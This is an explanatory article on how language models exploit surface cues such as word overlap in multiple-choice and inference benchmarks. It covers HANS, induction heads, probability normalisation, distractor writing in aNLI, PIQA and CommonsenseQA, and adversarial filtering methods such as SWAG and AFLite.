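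A low HEUR doesn't always mean that a model has learned the task. BERT-base's HEUR fell by 75 points, but its average accuracy over the two groups rose only from about 50% to 53%. It stopped relying on overlap without learning a much better way to choose answers. RoBERTa-large's average ended at 96%.

The results were weaker on other tasks. Bandel and colleagues also trained models to recognise paraphrases and tested them on pairs like "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". After six passes through the training data, RoBERTa-large had a HEUR of 70.9, slightly worse than RoBERTa-base's 68.2. In another test, models had to decide for each of 365 questions whether a passage contained the answer. The larger version of ELECTRA had about half the HEUR of the smaller one, but longer training made almost no difference.

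The MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule make up less than 0.1% of the training data, so a model has to learn from rare cases to overcome the rule. Bandel and colleagues speculate that size helps because larger models are already better at learning from rare cases before fine-tuning. They ranked 3,000 unseen sentences by the probability that a group of language models assigned them. The larger models predicted the improbable sentences 15% to 33% better than the smaller ones, but the probable sentences only 4% to 8% better.

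Larger size helped less reliably when models answered from a prompt without fine-tuning. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested chat models from 2023 on HANS pairs. Some prompts included three solved examples from MNLI, and others included an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

| Model and prompt | Overlap right (%) | Overlap wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
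| GPT-4, question only | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, three examples | 66.5 | 75.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, three examples | 97.5 | 48.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples | 100.0 | 3.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, question only | 66.9 | 40.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 74.4 | 69.7 |

With three examples, the largest Llama 2 model did about as badly as BERT-base after one pass. It got 57.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs, where a constant answer would get about 33%, so it wasn't giving the same answer to everything. The same model was far more balanced when it reasoned step by step, so its reliance on overlap depended heavily on the prompt.

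GPT-4 did well on the pairs in the table. It was less reliable on the second version of the rule, where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and scored 73.5% on the pairs where that rule gives the wrong answer.

### Copying raises the probability of an option

The cloze formulation, which scores each option by its probability as a continuation of the prompt, can favour options that resemble the question even if the model has had no training on questions. This is partly because language models are good at continuing repeated sequences.

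*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a circuit that continues repeated sequences using attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in a text to another. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. A head in an early layer stores at each position the token that came just before, so the position of C stores B. When the model reaches the second B, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to the position that stores B and makes C more probable as the next token.

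The mechanism works for sequences of random tokens, so the repeated text doesn't have to mean anything. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, it becomes more complex in larger models but follows the same principle.

If a tester used the cloze formulation on the question about James the turtle, induction heads would raise the probability of the distractor "made up his mind to be a better turtle", which copies the end of the story. Once the model had read the first few words of the distractor, most of the remaining words would become more probable. The right answer would gain less because it paraphrases the story.

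Repetition can also make single words more likely. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. All of them gave higher probabilities to tokens that had appeared earlier in the prompt, even randomly chosen ones. The effect was considerably larger when the earlier text made a false statement, so meaning influences its size.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the gain for a word w as a difference of log-probabilities, where c is the earlier text and q is the question:

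gain = log P(w | c, q) − log P(w | q)

Small increases in the probability of each word multiply across an option. Suppose two options would be equally probable, except that one contains three words from the prompt and repetition triples the probability of each word. That option becomes 27 times as probable as the other, which gives it a confidence of 0.96. The factor of three is invented, and these studies measured single tokens, not the scores of whole options, so the real effect on a benchmark could be much smaller.

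Copying might also explain some of the preference for options on the same subject. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of induction head that copies whole words or concepts instead of individual tokens and helps translate words. When they switched off the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The concept-copying heads could in principle make a related word more probable even if it isn't in the prompt, but the study didn't cover multiple-choice questions.

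None of this applies directly when the model answers with a letter, though such a model can still favour an option that resembles the question for other reasons, such as what it learned in training.

### What normalising corrects

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named another problem with scoring options by probability. A model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer, only one of which is an option. For instance, GPT-3 correctly prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but if the option reads "U.S. of A." instead, it prefers "Canada", because hardly anyone writes the country's name that way.

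Their remedy is a version of the PMI correction, which subtracts how probable the option is anyway:

normalised score = log P(option | prompt) − log P(option | neutral text)

The neutral text is a short phrase that suits the task, such as "the answer is:". This table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model under three kinds of scoring.

| Percent correct | Raw probability | Average per token | Normalised |
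| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Challenge Set | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC Easy Set | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Normalising helped on most but not all of the datasets that Holtzman and colleagues tried. HellaSwag asks for the best continuation of a passage, and its distractors are on topic but odd in themselves, so normalising discards useful evidence about how natural each option sounds. In the ARC Easy Set, the right answers are often stock phrases that are probable even without the question.

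Competition between wordings may not explain all of the improvement. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. They reversed the items so that the model scored the same sentence after each option, which removes the competition. This raised the raw score of a GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion parameters from 69.0% to 73.0%. But it lowered the largest GPT-3's score from 85.2% to 83.6%, whereas normalising had raised it to 89.2%. The reversed sentences may simply have been less natural.

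Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out that competition can't change the answer if the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In their whirlpool bath example, the leftover probability is 0.10. Even if all of it belonged to other names for a puddle, the puddle would only reach 0.45, still below the bath's 0.55.

When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, this condition held for at least 95% of items with the instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following instructions. In that setting, normalising generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models.

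Normalising doesn't remove the advantage from copying. As Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, the normalised score measures how much the prompt raises the probability of an option. Copying is one of the ways in which the prompt does that, and the formula for the gain from repeated words is also a difference between log-probabilities with and without the earlier text. The figures in this example are invented:

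| | Right answer, a paraphrase | Distractor, repeats the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability after neutral text | −22 | −19 |
| Gain from fitting the question | +6 | +2 |
| Gain from repeated words | 0 | +5 |
| Log-probability after the prompt | −16 | −12 |
| Normalised score | 6 | 7 |

Normalising removes the 3 points the distractor gains from being more common, but not the 5 it gains from copying, so the distractor still scores higher. Without those 5 points, the right answer would score higher with or without normalising. A tester sees only the totals, so can't tell how much of the gain came from copying.

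### Tests on more recent models

The most direct test would be to rewrite a wrong option to share more words with the prompt, while keeping it just as wrong, and see whether a model picks it more often. Recent studies have varied overlap or similarity in other ways.

*First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) studied problems containing irrelevant statements, which a model may mistakenly use in its step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 used such a statement 67.1% of the time when it overlapped with the question and 35.5% of the time when it did not. For GPT-4, the figures were 35.5% and 21.1%, so the better model was less affected. The effect did not appear on a second, artificial set of problems, where GPT-3.5 used overlapping statements 15.0% of the time and other irrelevant statements 21.0% of the time, and GPT-4 almost never used either kind. The study varied statements in the problem rather than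 answer options.

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, placed extra problems next to the one the model had to solve and varied how similar they were to it. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Similar problems lowered accuracy in mathematics, and lowered it more in analogies, where they suggested a competing rule. They didn't lower it in a task about chains of events, because the names in the question identified the right chain. Similarity lowered accuracy when it made the relevant information harder to pick out, which suggests that its effect on answer options might also vary by task.

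*CHARM* (2026), a benchmark for models that play characters from different cultures, used cosine similarity to find questions whose distractors were close in meaning to the correct answer. These were consistently harder for the models tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, than questions with less similar distractors. But a distractor can resemble the correct answer without being any closer to the prompt, and similar options are harder to tell apart even for a reader who understands the question.

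*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to do worse on sentence pairs that shared less wording. This is a correlation across existing datasets, and pairs with less overlap also tended to have longer sentences, so overlap may not be the cause.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on MNLI items with the nouns removed. Qwen3.8-27B kept 63% of its advantage over guessing and answered about 68% of the items correctly. Grok 4.7, a reasoning model, kept 43% of its advantage, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72%. Without nouns, a sentence pair often doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, so in many cases the models must have used something else. That could be overlap among the remaining words, a tell-tale word, or memory of the original items, and removing nouns doesn't show which.

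## Writing wrong answers that stay close to the question

One defence against word matching is to write options that share the same words with the prompt. A writer can do this by changing only a word or two of the right answer to create the distractor. In the pillow item from PIQA, the right answer is "Blow into a trash bag and tie with rubber band", and the distractor replaces "trash bag" with "tin can". Neither option shares a word with the goal, "Make an outdoor pillow", so choosing between them by word overlap is a guess.

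More generally, suppose that both options have n different words and that the writer replaced k of them. The words that stayed the same cancel out of the margin, which leaves

margin = (a − b) / n

Here a is the number of removed words that occur in the prompt, and b is the number of added words that do. Neither can be larger than k, so a small edit keeps the margin small. But the overlap rule depends only on which option scores higher, so it works as well with a small margin as with a large one. To make the rule useless, the margin has to be exactly zero, and that depends on which words the writer changes. If the goal had been "Make an outdoor pillow from a trash bag", the overlaps would have been 0.3 and 0.1, and the same two-word edit would have revealed the answer.

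### The missing middle of a story

The name aNLI stands for abductive natural language inference, where abduction means reasoning from observations to their most likely explanation. It is easy to confuse with ANLI (Adversarial NLI), the subject of *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020). In ANLI, workers wrote sentences to fool a particular model, which had to decide whether a passage implied each sentence, contradicted it or did neither.

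Bhagavatula and colleagues collected the aNLI items in three steps:

1. They took the opening and closing sentences of five-sentence stories from an existing collection, ROCStories. These are the two observations.
2. Crowd workers wrote a sentence about what happened in between. It had to have fewer than ten words, be simple enough for a child, and use names instead of pronouns where possible.
3. Other workers changed a few words of that sentence to make the story unlikely or inconsistent. They had to stay on topic. In a story about doctors, for example, they could mention health or a diagnosis but not aliens.

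The rule about names probably helps to equalise overlap, since a name that occurs in the observations will tend to appear in both options. The limit on changes still allows a worker to replace about half of a sentence. Bhagavatula and colleagues give the limit as five words in the main text and four in the appendix, and the sentences average between eight and nine words.

A distractor that stays on topic has to be wrong because of how it fits the story. When crowd workers examined 1,000 test items, they judged that 32.5% of the distractors were unlikely to follow the first observation and 45.3% were unlikely to lead to the second. The other 22.2% made a coherent story that was less plausible than the right answer.

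Several workers handled each story, so a story in the training set has about four plausible middles and nine implausible ones. Each test item has only one of each, and the researchers used a trained model to help choose pairs that are hard to tell apart. They could pair any plausible middle with any implausible one for the same story, so the wrong answer in a test item isn't necessarily an edit of the right answer.

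The Dotty item seems to be a case of this. Changing "Dotty call some close friends to chat" to "Dotty ate something bad" takes six word edits, more than either limit allows. In another item, Kat is hungry at lunchtime and later enjoys lunch outside with her coworkers. The right answer is "Kat went to get a salad" and the wrong answer is "Kat decided to take a nap instead of eating", which are also six edits apart.

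The options in some aNLI items therefore still differ in overlap. It is higher for the wrong answer in the Dotty item (1/4 against 1/7) and for the right answer in the Kat item (2/6 against 2/9). In each item, both options share the same number of words with the prompt, so their overlaps differ only because one option is longer. These length differences largely even out across the dataset. In the test set, right answers average 8.54 words and wrong answers 8.53.

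Bhagavatula and colleagues also checked for surface cues directly by training a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, on features such as length, overlap and sentiment. It chose the right option 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing with 3,059 test items. A second classifier, which used averaged word embeddings of the observations and the option, scored 50.5%.

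This is good evidence that simple overlap doesn't help on aNLI, but it doesn't show that the careful writing is the reason. The researchers ran the check on the finished dataset, after a model had helped to choose the pairs. Overlap would also score near 50% if it favoured the right answer about as often as the wrong one, and the Dotty and Kat items suggest that this is happening to some extent.

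Topical relatedness doesn't seem to help much either. Kadiķis, Srivastav and Klinger (2022), in *Embarrassingly Simple Performance Prediction for Abductive Natural Language Inference*, turned the observations and each option into embeddings and picked the option with the higher cosine similarity. Across 17 pre-trained models, this method got between 48.75% and 52.74% of the 1,532 validation items right. Classifiers trained on top of the same models scored between 58% and 89%, so the models contained information about the right answer that cosine similarity did not capture. The models were not trained to make cosine similarity track meaning, and embeddings designed for that might provide a stronger cue.

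### Goals, solutions and tricks

For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues first asked workers to think of a task and a tool for it, but the workers kept coming back to common kitchen and garage tools. The researchers then gave each worker a link to a project on instructables.com, a website where people explain how to make things. The worker took inspiration from the project to write two sets of three texts:

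- the goal, a physical task that makes sense without the project
- the solution, a correct and preferably clever way to do it
- the trick, a similar answer that would lead someone to make a mistake

On the form, the researchers asked workers for a "topically related" trick and warned them against obvious ones, such as replacing cooking oil with motor oil. The workers often changed a number, added a negation or swapped an object for a similar one that wouldn't work. Other workers then answered the items, with a button available to highlight the differences between the two options. The researchers removed items on which people disagreed.

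This table applies the overlap formula to three PIQA items, counting repeated words once.

| Goal | Right answer and distractor | Overlap of right answer | Overlap of distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Make an outdoor pillow" | "trash bag" or "tin can" in the same sentence | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| "How do you reduce wear and tear on the nonstick finish of muffin pans?" | "paper liners" or "grease and flour" in the same sentence | 7/19 | 7/19 |
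| "Best way to pierce ears" | go to a professional, or use a needle half an inch thick | 2/15 | 5/20 |

Over a third of the words in each muffin option also appear in the goal, but the overlap is the same for both options, so it can't be used to tell them apart. In the ear item, the options are two separately worded pieces of advice, and the distractor overlaps more because it repeats the whole goal.

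Items like the first two are more common. Bisk and colleagues measured the edit distance between the options, which is the smallest number of word replacements, insertions or deletions needed to turn one into the other. It was one or two for roughly 60% of the pairs.

Their other statistics are mostly about cues in the options alone. Solutions and tricks both average 21.3 words, so length is unlikely to reveal the answer. The vocabularies of the two groups overlap by at least 85% for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. That figure compares all the solutions in the dataset with all the tricks, not the two options in an item. This overlap makes words that occur only in wrong answers less of a concern, but a word can appear in both groups and still be much more common in one.

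None of these figures measures overlap with the goal. Edit distance comes closest, because when two options differ by one word, their overlap with the goal can differ only if the goal contains one of the two differing words. Goals average 7.8 words, so they probably don't often contain either one.

### When the two solutions are less alike

Bisk and colleagues broke down RoBERTa's accuracy by the edit distance between the two solutions and found that the model did somewhat worse as the distance increased, even though options that differ by a single word might seem the hardest to tell apart.

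One likely reason is that a small edit narrows the knowledge an item requires. For the pillow item, the model only has to compare a trash bag with a tin can. When the options describe different methods, the model may have to evaluate several steps in each, and sometimes both methods work but one is more convenient. In one such item, the goal is to keep all the clocks in a house accurate, and the options are to buy digital clocks or to have someone stand by a solar clock and shout the time.

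RoBERTa also had more practice with small edits, because they make up most of the training items. Before the test, the researchers had used a model to remove items with strong cues. If those cues were more common in pairs with very different wording, the remaining pairs of that kind would be unusually hard. Bisk and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately, so the result doesn't show that a larger edit in itself makes an item harder.

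RoBERTa doesn't seem to have benefited much from the extra surface differences in the more distant pairs. If it had relied heavily on overlap or length, and these had usually pointed to the right answer, its accuracy should have gone up with distance.

The single-word edits better show what RoBERTa could do when overlap helped little. It got 79.2% of the validation items right overall. It scored 90% where the options differed by "spoon", but only 75% for "water" and 66% for "freeze". For "before", "after", "top" and "bottom", its accuracy was close to chance. In one item, it chose wrongly between pushing a straw through a strawberry from the top or from the bottom to remove the stem.

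Bisk and colleagues suggest that spoons are easier because they have fewer uses than water, but topical relatedness could also explain the pattern. "Spoon" is usually replaced with something like "fork", "knife" or "toothpick", and a model might pick whichever word is most related to the rest of the item. Picking by relatedness wouldn't work for "top" and "bottom", which are about equally related to strawberries. The PIQA results don't rule out this explanation, because small edits can equalise lexical overlap without equalising relatedness.

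### Other ways to find related distractors

The options in *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) average 1.5 words, so there is little to edit. Most come from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph that stores everyday facts as links between concepts. A worker would see "river" with three places that the graph links to it, "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", and write three questions, each with a different one of these places as its answer. One question asks where you can stand on a river to watch falling water without getting wet. The answer is "bridge", but a model that relies on association might pick "waterfall".

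Each of these three options is right once and wrong twice, so a model can't learn that "waterfall" is usually the answer. Workers then added two more distractors to each question, one from the graph and one of their own.

To see how much the related distractors mattered, Talmor and colleagues replaced them with random concepts from the graph.

| Percent correct | Related distractors | Random distractors |
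| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Cosine similarity, GloVe embeddings | 22.3 | 26.8 |
| Cosine similarity, Numberbatch embeddings | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| GPT | 45.5 | 87.2 |
| BERT-large | 55.9 | 92.3 |

With random distractors, choosing the option closest in meaning to the question could get more than half the items right without any training on the benchmark. Related distractors cut this method's lead over guessing from 34 points to 9. The drop was this large partly because of the embeddings used. Numberbatch draws on ConceptNet itself, so it is especially good at recognising concepts that the graph links. GloVe doesn't draw on ConceptNet, and its cosine similarities were poor at identifying the right answer with either kind of distractor.

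Talmor and colleagues had told workers to avoid words closely tied to the answer, such as "open" when the answer is "door", but they still found surface clues in 35% of a sample of 100 items. BERT-large answered 77.7% of the items with these clues correctly. One such question asks what people have a good sense of if they laugh when surprised, and the answer, "humor", completes the stock phrase "sense of humor".

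SocialIQA asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, with three options per question. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *Social IQA*, asked workers to write some of the distractors directly and took others from answers to a different question about the same story. In one item, Alex spills food all over the floor, and the question is what Alex will want to do next. In a separate task, workers read the same story and said what Alex needed to do before the spill. Their answers, such as "get ready to eat", are wrong for the original question.

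This method avoids the changes in style that can appear when people try to write something false. Sap and colleagues found that the switched answers were within 0.1 standard deviations of the right ones in emotional tone, closer than the distractors that workers wrote directly. The switched answers also fit the story, so matching by topic doesn't rule them out. In another item, Remy is checking into a hotel, and BERT-large answered that she will want to "arrive at a hotel" next.

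Some more recent benchmarks use a language model to write the distractors. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) first used answers to other questions as distractors, but these could be obviously irrelevant. For one question about a European country, none of them was a place. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote distractors that fit the question better. But model-written distractors may have patterns of their own. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that distractors from different language models were similar to one another but generally not to those written by people.

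*Global PIQA* (2025), which covers more than 100 languages, relies mainly on human writers and follows the original PIQA approach. Contributors had to make the two solutions as similar as possible. For languages with enough items, the organisers also dropped pairs whose lengths differed by more than 25 bytes, or about 25 letters in English. Sixteen of the 146 groups of contributors used language models to draft items. Two of these groups reported keeping 14.6% and 22.0% of their drafts.

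### What small edits leave in place

A small edit can make an option sound odd whatever the prompt is. People tie trash bags with rubber bands more often than they tie tin cans, so a language model may give the right answer a higher probability even without a prompt saying that the goal is to make a pillow. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, by scoring each option's average log-probability per token with and without the prompt.

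On PIQA, Gopher scored 80.5% with the goal and 73.2% without it, so it could get most of its advantage over guessing from the options alone. On SocialIQA, it scored 50.2% with the prompt and 36.3% without it, only three points above guessing. This fits the idea that an honest answer to a different question sounds more natural than an answer deliberately made wrong.

SocialIQA does contain some such cues, however. When Sap and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large without the stories and questions, it still got 45.5% right. BERT-large could learn patterns specific to the dataset, whereas Gopher had no training on the benchmark and could only score options by their probability as text.

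Edits can also give away the answer if writers tend to make the same kinds of changes, though only through the words that differ between the options. For example, if PIQA workers often added "not" to make a solution wrong, a model could learn to avoid options that contain it.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, studied when editing removes this kind of cue from a dataset with two labels. They showed that, if the dataset is already biased, the practical way to remove the bias is to change the label in about half of the edits. The proof assumes that edits to different words are independent, which they admit is unrealistic for human writers, but the data they examined fit the prediction. In a set of yes/no questions, the median word had a label-change rate of 43%, and the edited questions had almost no tell-tale words. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed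 the label, and the edited reviews had about as many tell-tale words as the originals.

When workers write distractors for aNLI or PIQA, every successful edit turns a right answer into a wrong one. The result doesn't apply exactly to these datasets, because they keep the original next to the edited version, but it suggests that small edits alone won't remove cues in the changed words. Both teams filtered their items afterwards, partly for this reason.

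A different limit concerns what a model learns from such items. Suppose a classifier's score for an option has two parts: u, which reflects how well the option answers the question, and c times the option's overlap, where c is the strength of the model's preference for overlap. The gap that determines the model's confidence is then:

gap = (u₁ − u₂) + c × (overlap₁ − overlap₂)

If the overlaps are equal, the second term is zero for any value of c. A model with a strong preference for overlap then gives the same answers as a model with none, and fine-tuning on these items has no direct effect on c. Real networks don't keep the two parts separate, so c might still change as a side effect, but the items don't push it towards zero. BERT's accuracy gap on RACE closed only when 90% of the training items contradicted the overlap rule, and an item with equal overlap doesn't contradict it.

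Equal overlap does make the test itself fairer. If the options were also equally related to the prompt, Model B from the first section, which knows 55% of the answers and otherwise follows similarity, would have to guess on the rest. It would score 77.5%, below the 80% of Model A, which knows more. But Model B would still favor similar options when it could, and this would affect its answers again on a test like MCTest.

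## Filtering out the items a model finds easy

Careful writing can give two options the same word overlap with the prompt. But people who write thousands of items fall into habits, and a model can learn those habits instead of the task. *Swag* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to reduce the accidental cues these habits leave, known as annotation artifacts.

The method uses a model, known as the adversary, to find these cues. The makers of a dataset train the adversary on some of the items and see which of the others it answers easily. They then give those items harder options or delete them. They assume that an item must contain a cue if a model of limited ability answers it easily. This is plausible when the adversary is a small program that only picks up style, but less so when it is BERT, which might answer correctly without a cue.

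### Distractors written by a language model

SWAG contains 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. The prompt is a caption followed by the start of the next one, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The right answer, "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", completes the real caption. A language model wrote 1,023 other endings for each prompt, and Zellers and colleagues chose among them as follows:

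1. Give each prompt nine of the generated endings as distractors.
2. Train the adversary on a random 80% of the items.
3. In the other 20%, find distractors that the adversary scores below the right answer. Replace two of them per item with unused endings that it scores higher.
4. Split the items again and repeat until the adversary's accuracy stops falling.

The adversary combined four small models. One used the lengths of the texts and the probabilities a language model assigned to them, and the other three used patterns in the words of the second sentence. Their combined accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the surviving endings and removed the gibberish, which left three distractors per question.

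The best model in the study scored 59.2% on the filtered test set, against 25% for guessing and 88% for people. A model given only the endings still got about 43% right, so the filter had left some cues in place. Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that subtle artifacts probably remain, because the model they used for filtering used only stylistic features, mainly from the second sentence.

For the same reason, the adversary could not directly detect when an ending repeated words from the first sentence. One of the simplest models in the study averaged the word embeddings of each text and learned which averages go together. It scored 31.4% with the second sentence alone and 35.1% with the first sentence added, so matching the vocabulary of the two sentences helped only slightly.

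Individual items show that the best model sometimes, but not always, prefers an ending that shares words with the prompt. For a prompt that begins "He is up a tree", it was 97% confident in the right answer, "stands underneath the tree", which was the only ending to mention a tree. In another item, an old man rides a small bumper car and the question is what several people do. The model gave 77% to "get in the parking lot" and only 7% to the right answer, in which they get stuck with other bumper cars, even though that ending repeats the word "bumper".

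The models used to filter SWAG were too weak to make it hard for later models. *HellaSwag* (2019), a successor that also uses generated endings, reports that filtering with SWAG's stylistic models barely lowers the accuracy of BERT-Large. Filtering with BERT-Base, which has about a third of BERT-Large's parameters, leaves BERT-Large at 63%. The generated text also has to fall within a range of complexity that *HellaSwag* calls a "Goldilocks zone", where people can recognize the endings as nonsense but the models of the time can't.

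Later models may correctly reject endings that make no sense to people. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) examines grammar errors and nonsensical text in HellaSwag, still one of the most popular commonsense tests. An error makes an ending less probable as text, which can lead a model to reject a distractor without considering the prompt, or to reject the right answer.

### How BERT chose the pairs in aNLI

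Bhagavatula and colleagues adapted the SWAG method in three ways. People wrote the distractors, so a model couldn't pick the right answer by telling human text from machine text. Each story had a pool of right answers as well as a pool of wrong ones. The adversary was BERT, which read the observations along with the options.

The algorithm starts with one plausible and one implausible sentence for each story. Bhagavatula and colleagues ran it for 50 rounds, each with these steps:

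1. Split the stories at random into two parts.
2. Fine-tune BERT on the first part.
3. For each story in the second part, subtract BERT's score for the implausible sentence from its score for the plausible one. A positive gap means that BERT picks the right answer.
4. If the gap is negative, keep the pair. If it is positive, replace the pair, with a probability called the swap rate, by another from the two pools that has a smaller gap.
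5. Put the two parts back together for the next round.

This invented example has two sentences in each pool. A worker made implausible sentences A and B by editing plausible sentences A and B, respectively. The table shows the gap for each possible pair.

| | Implausible A (score 0.4) | Implausible B (score 1.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible A (score 2.5) | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Plausible B (score 1.6) | 1.2 | −0.3 |

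If the story starts with the two A sentences, BERT gets the item right by a wide margin, and the other three pairs would all be harder. If the algorithm picks plausible A and implausible B, BERT still gets the item right, but only by 0.6. The two options are then no longer edits of each other, which seems to have happened with the Dotty item. If the algorithm picks the two B sentences, BERT gets the item wrong, and the pair stays unless BERT gets it right in a later round after training on different stories.

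A real story offers more choice. With four plausible and nine implausible sentences, there are 36 possible pairs.

The swap rate falls as the rounds go on, so that the dataset settles down. In round i, counting from 0 to 49, it is

swap rate = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + exp(0.3 × (i − 37.5)))

This is almost exactly 1 at the start, so nearly all of BERT's early successes lead to a swap. It is still 0.92 in round 30, then drops to 0.28 in round 45 and 0.22 in the last round.

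The validation and test sets contain only the pairs that survived this process. The training set keeps all 72,046 plausible and 166,820 implausible sentences that the workers wrote for its 17,801 stories. A model can therefore learn an artifact from the training set that no longer works in the test set, or that points to the wrong answer there. This mismatch, rather than a lack of common sense, could explain some of the drop in accuracy after filtering.

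### Deleting items with AFLite

PIQA's workers wrote one solution and one trick for each goal, so there was no pool to draw replacements from. Bisk and colleagues used AFLite, a method that deletes whole items. Sakaguchi and colleagues had developed it for WinoGrande, where it works like this:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 items, then discard them. Use this model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 or so items into an embedding.
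2. Train 64 linear classifiers to predict the right option from the embedding, each on a different random set of 10,000 items. A linear classifier only adds up the numbers in the embedding with fixed weights, so it takes little time to train.
3. Have each classifier predict the answers to the items it did not train on.
4. Give every item a score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
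5. Delete up to 500 items with the highest scores, provided they score at least 0.75.
6. Repeat until a round deletes fewer than 500 items or fewer than 10,000 are left.

In the first round, each item is left out of the training sets of about 50 of the 64 classifiers. If 41 of those 50 predict its answer correctly, its score is 41/50, or 0.82. That is above the threshold, but the item is removed in this round only if its score is also among the 500 highest. With 37 correct predictions, its score would be 0.74 and it would stay.

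The scores become less reliable as the dataset shrinks. When 12,500 items are left, each classifier trains on most of them, and only about 13 classifiers predict the answer to any one item. Ten correct predictions are then enough to delete it. If the classifiers guessed independently, an item would reach that number by luck almost 5% of the time. Classifiers with similar training sets tend to make the same guesses, which makes this even more likely. AFLite therefore probably deletes some items that contain no cue.

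Sakaguchi and colleagues ended up with 12,282 items. To check the effect, they reduced the embeddings to a single number per item and compared the distribution p of this number when the first option is correct with its distribution q when the second is. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x))

The sum runs over all values x, and the result is 0 if the distributions are identical. AFLite lowered the result from 2.53 to 0.12, whereas deleting items at random lowered it only to 2.51. The position of an item's embedding was a strong clue to the correct option before filtering and a very weak one afterwards. A large drop was to be expected, however, because AFLite had used the same embeddings to choose what to delete.

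The researchers also tried a filter that removed items with tell-tale words. It only reduced the divergence to 2.42, so most of the patterns AFLite found involved more than single words. In one deleted item, a monkey loves playing with some balls but ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A model can answer by matching the positive word "exciting" with the object the monkey loves. Shortcuts like this don't depend on any particular word, and a person checking items one by one could easily miss them.

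According to *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020), an ideal filter would find the subset of items on which simple classifiers, trained on some of the subset and tested on the rest, have the lowest possible accuracy. Checking every subset is impractical, since even 100 items have about 10³⁰ of them. AFLite instead deletes the highest-scoring items, recalculates the scores and repeats. This is a reasonable approximation because the expected accuracy on a subset is the average of its items' scores.

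One test of AFLite used artificial data in which each point belonged to one of two concentric circles. A linear classifier can't separate the circles, so 75% of the points were given extra numbers that revealed the answer. AFLite removed most of these points. The linear classifier then did badly, while a classifier that could draw curved boundaries still solved the task. This is the best case for the method, because the cue was simple and the real task required a curved boundary. In a benchmark, a linear classifier working on BERT's embeddings may answer correctly because the embeddings encode relevant knowledge, even if the item contains no such cue.

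For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues made the embeddings with BERT-Large after fine-tuning it on 5,000 items. They also used AFLite to filter the training set.

### What models and people scored

Before any filtering, BERT got 88% of aNLI items right and the first GPT got 80%. Bhagavatula and colleagues made two filtered versions, one with GPT as the adversary and one, which they published, with BERT. They fine-tuned five copies of each model for each version, and the table shows the average accuracy.

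| Percent correct on aNLI | GPT as adversary | BERT as adversary (published) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 52.6 | 63.1 |
| BERT, options only | 55.9 | 59.5 |
| BERT, first observation and options | 63.9 | 63.5 |
| BERT, second observation and options | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| BERT, each observation separately | 65.3 | 68.9 |
| BERT, both observations together | 72.0 | 68.6 |
| People | – | 91.4 |

Guessing gives about 50% accuracy. BERT's best score on the published test set was 68.9%, more than 22 points below human accuracy. It could score 59.5% without the observations, so cues in the options account for about half of its lead over guessing.

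In a sample of 1,000 test items, BERT's accuracy varied with the kind of item. It got 73.6% right when the distractor was unlikely to follow the first observation, but 62.5% when the distractor made a coherent but less plausible story. It scored 72.6% on items with emotional words and only 56.8% on those involving numbers. Bhagavatula and colleagues note that the emotional items contain strong textual cues. One such cue could be a match between a happy ending and a happy event.

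On PIQA, the smallest of the three models came second:

| Model | Parameters | Percent correct on PIQA's test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 124 million | 69.2 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 66.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 77.1 |

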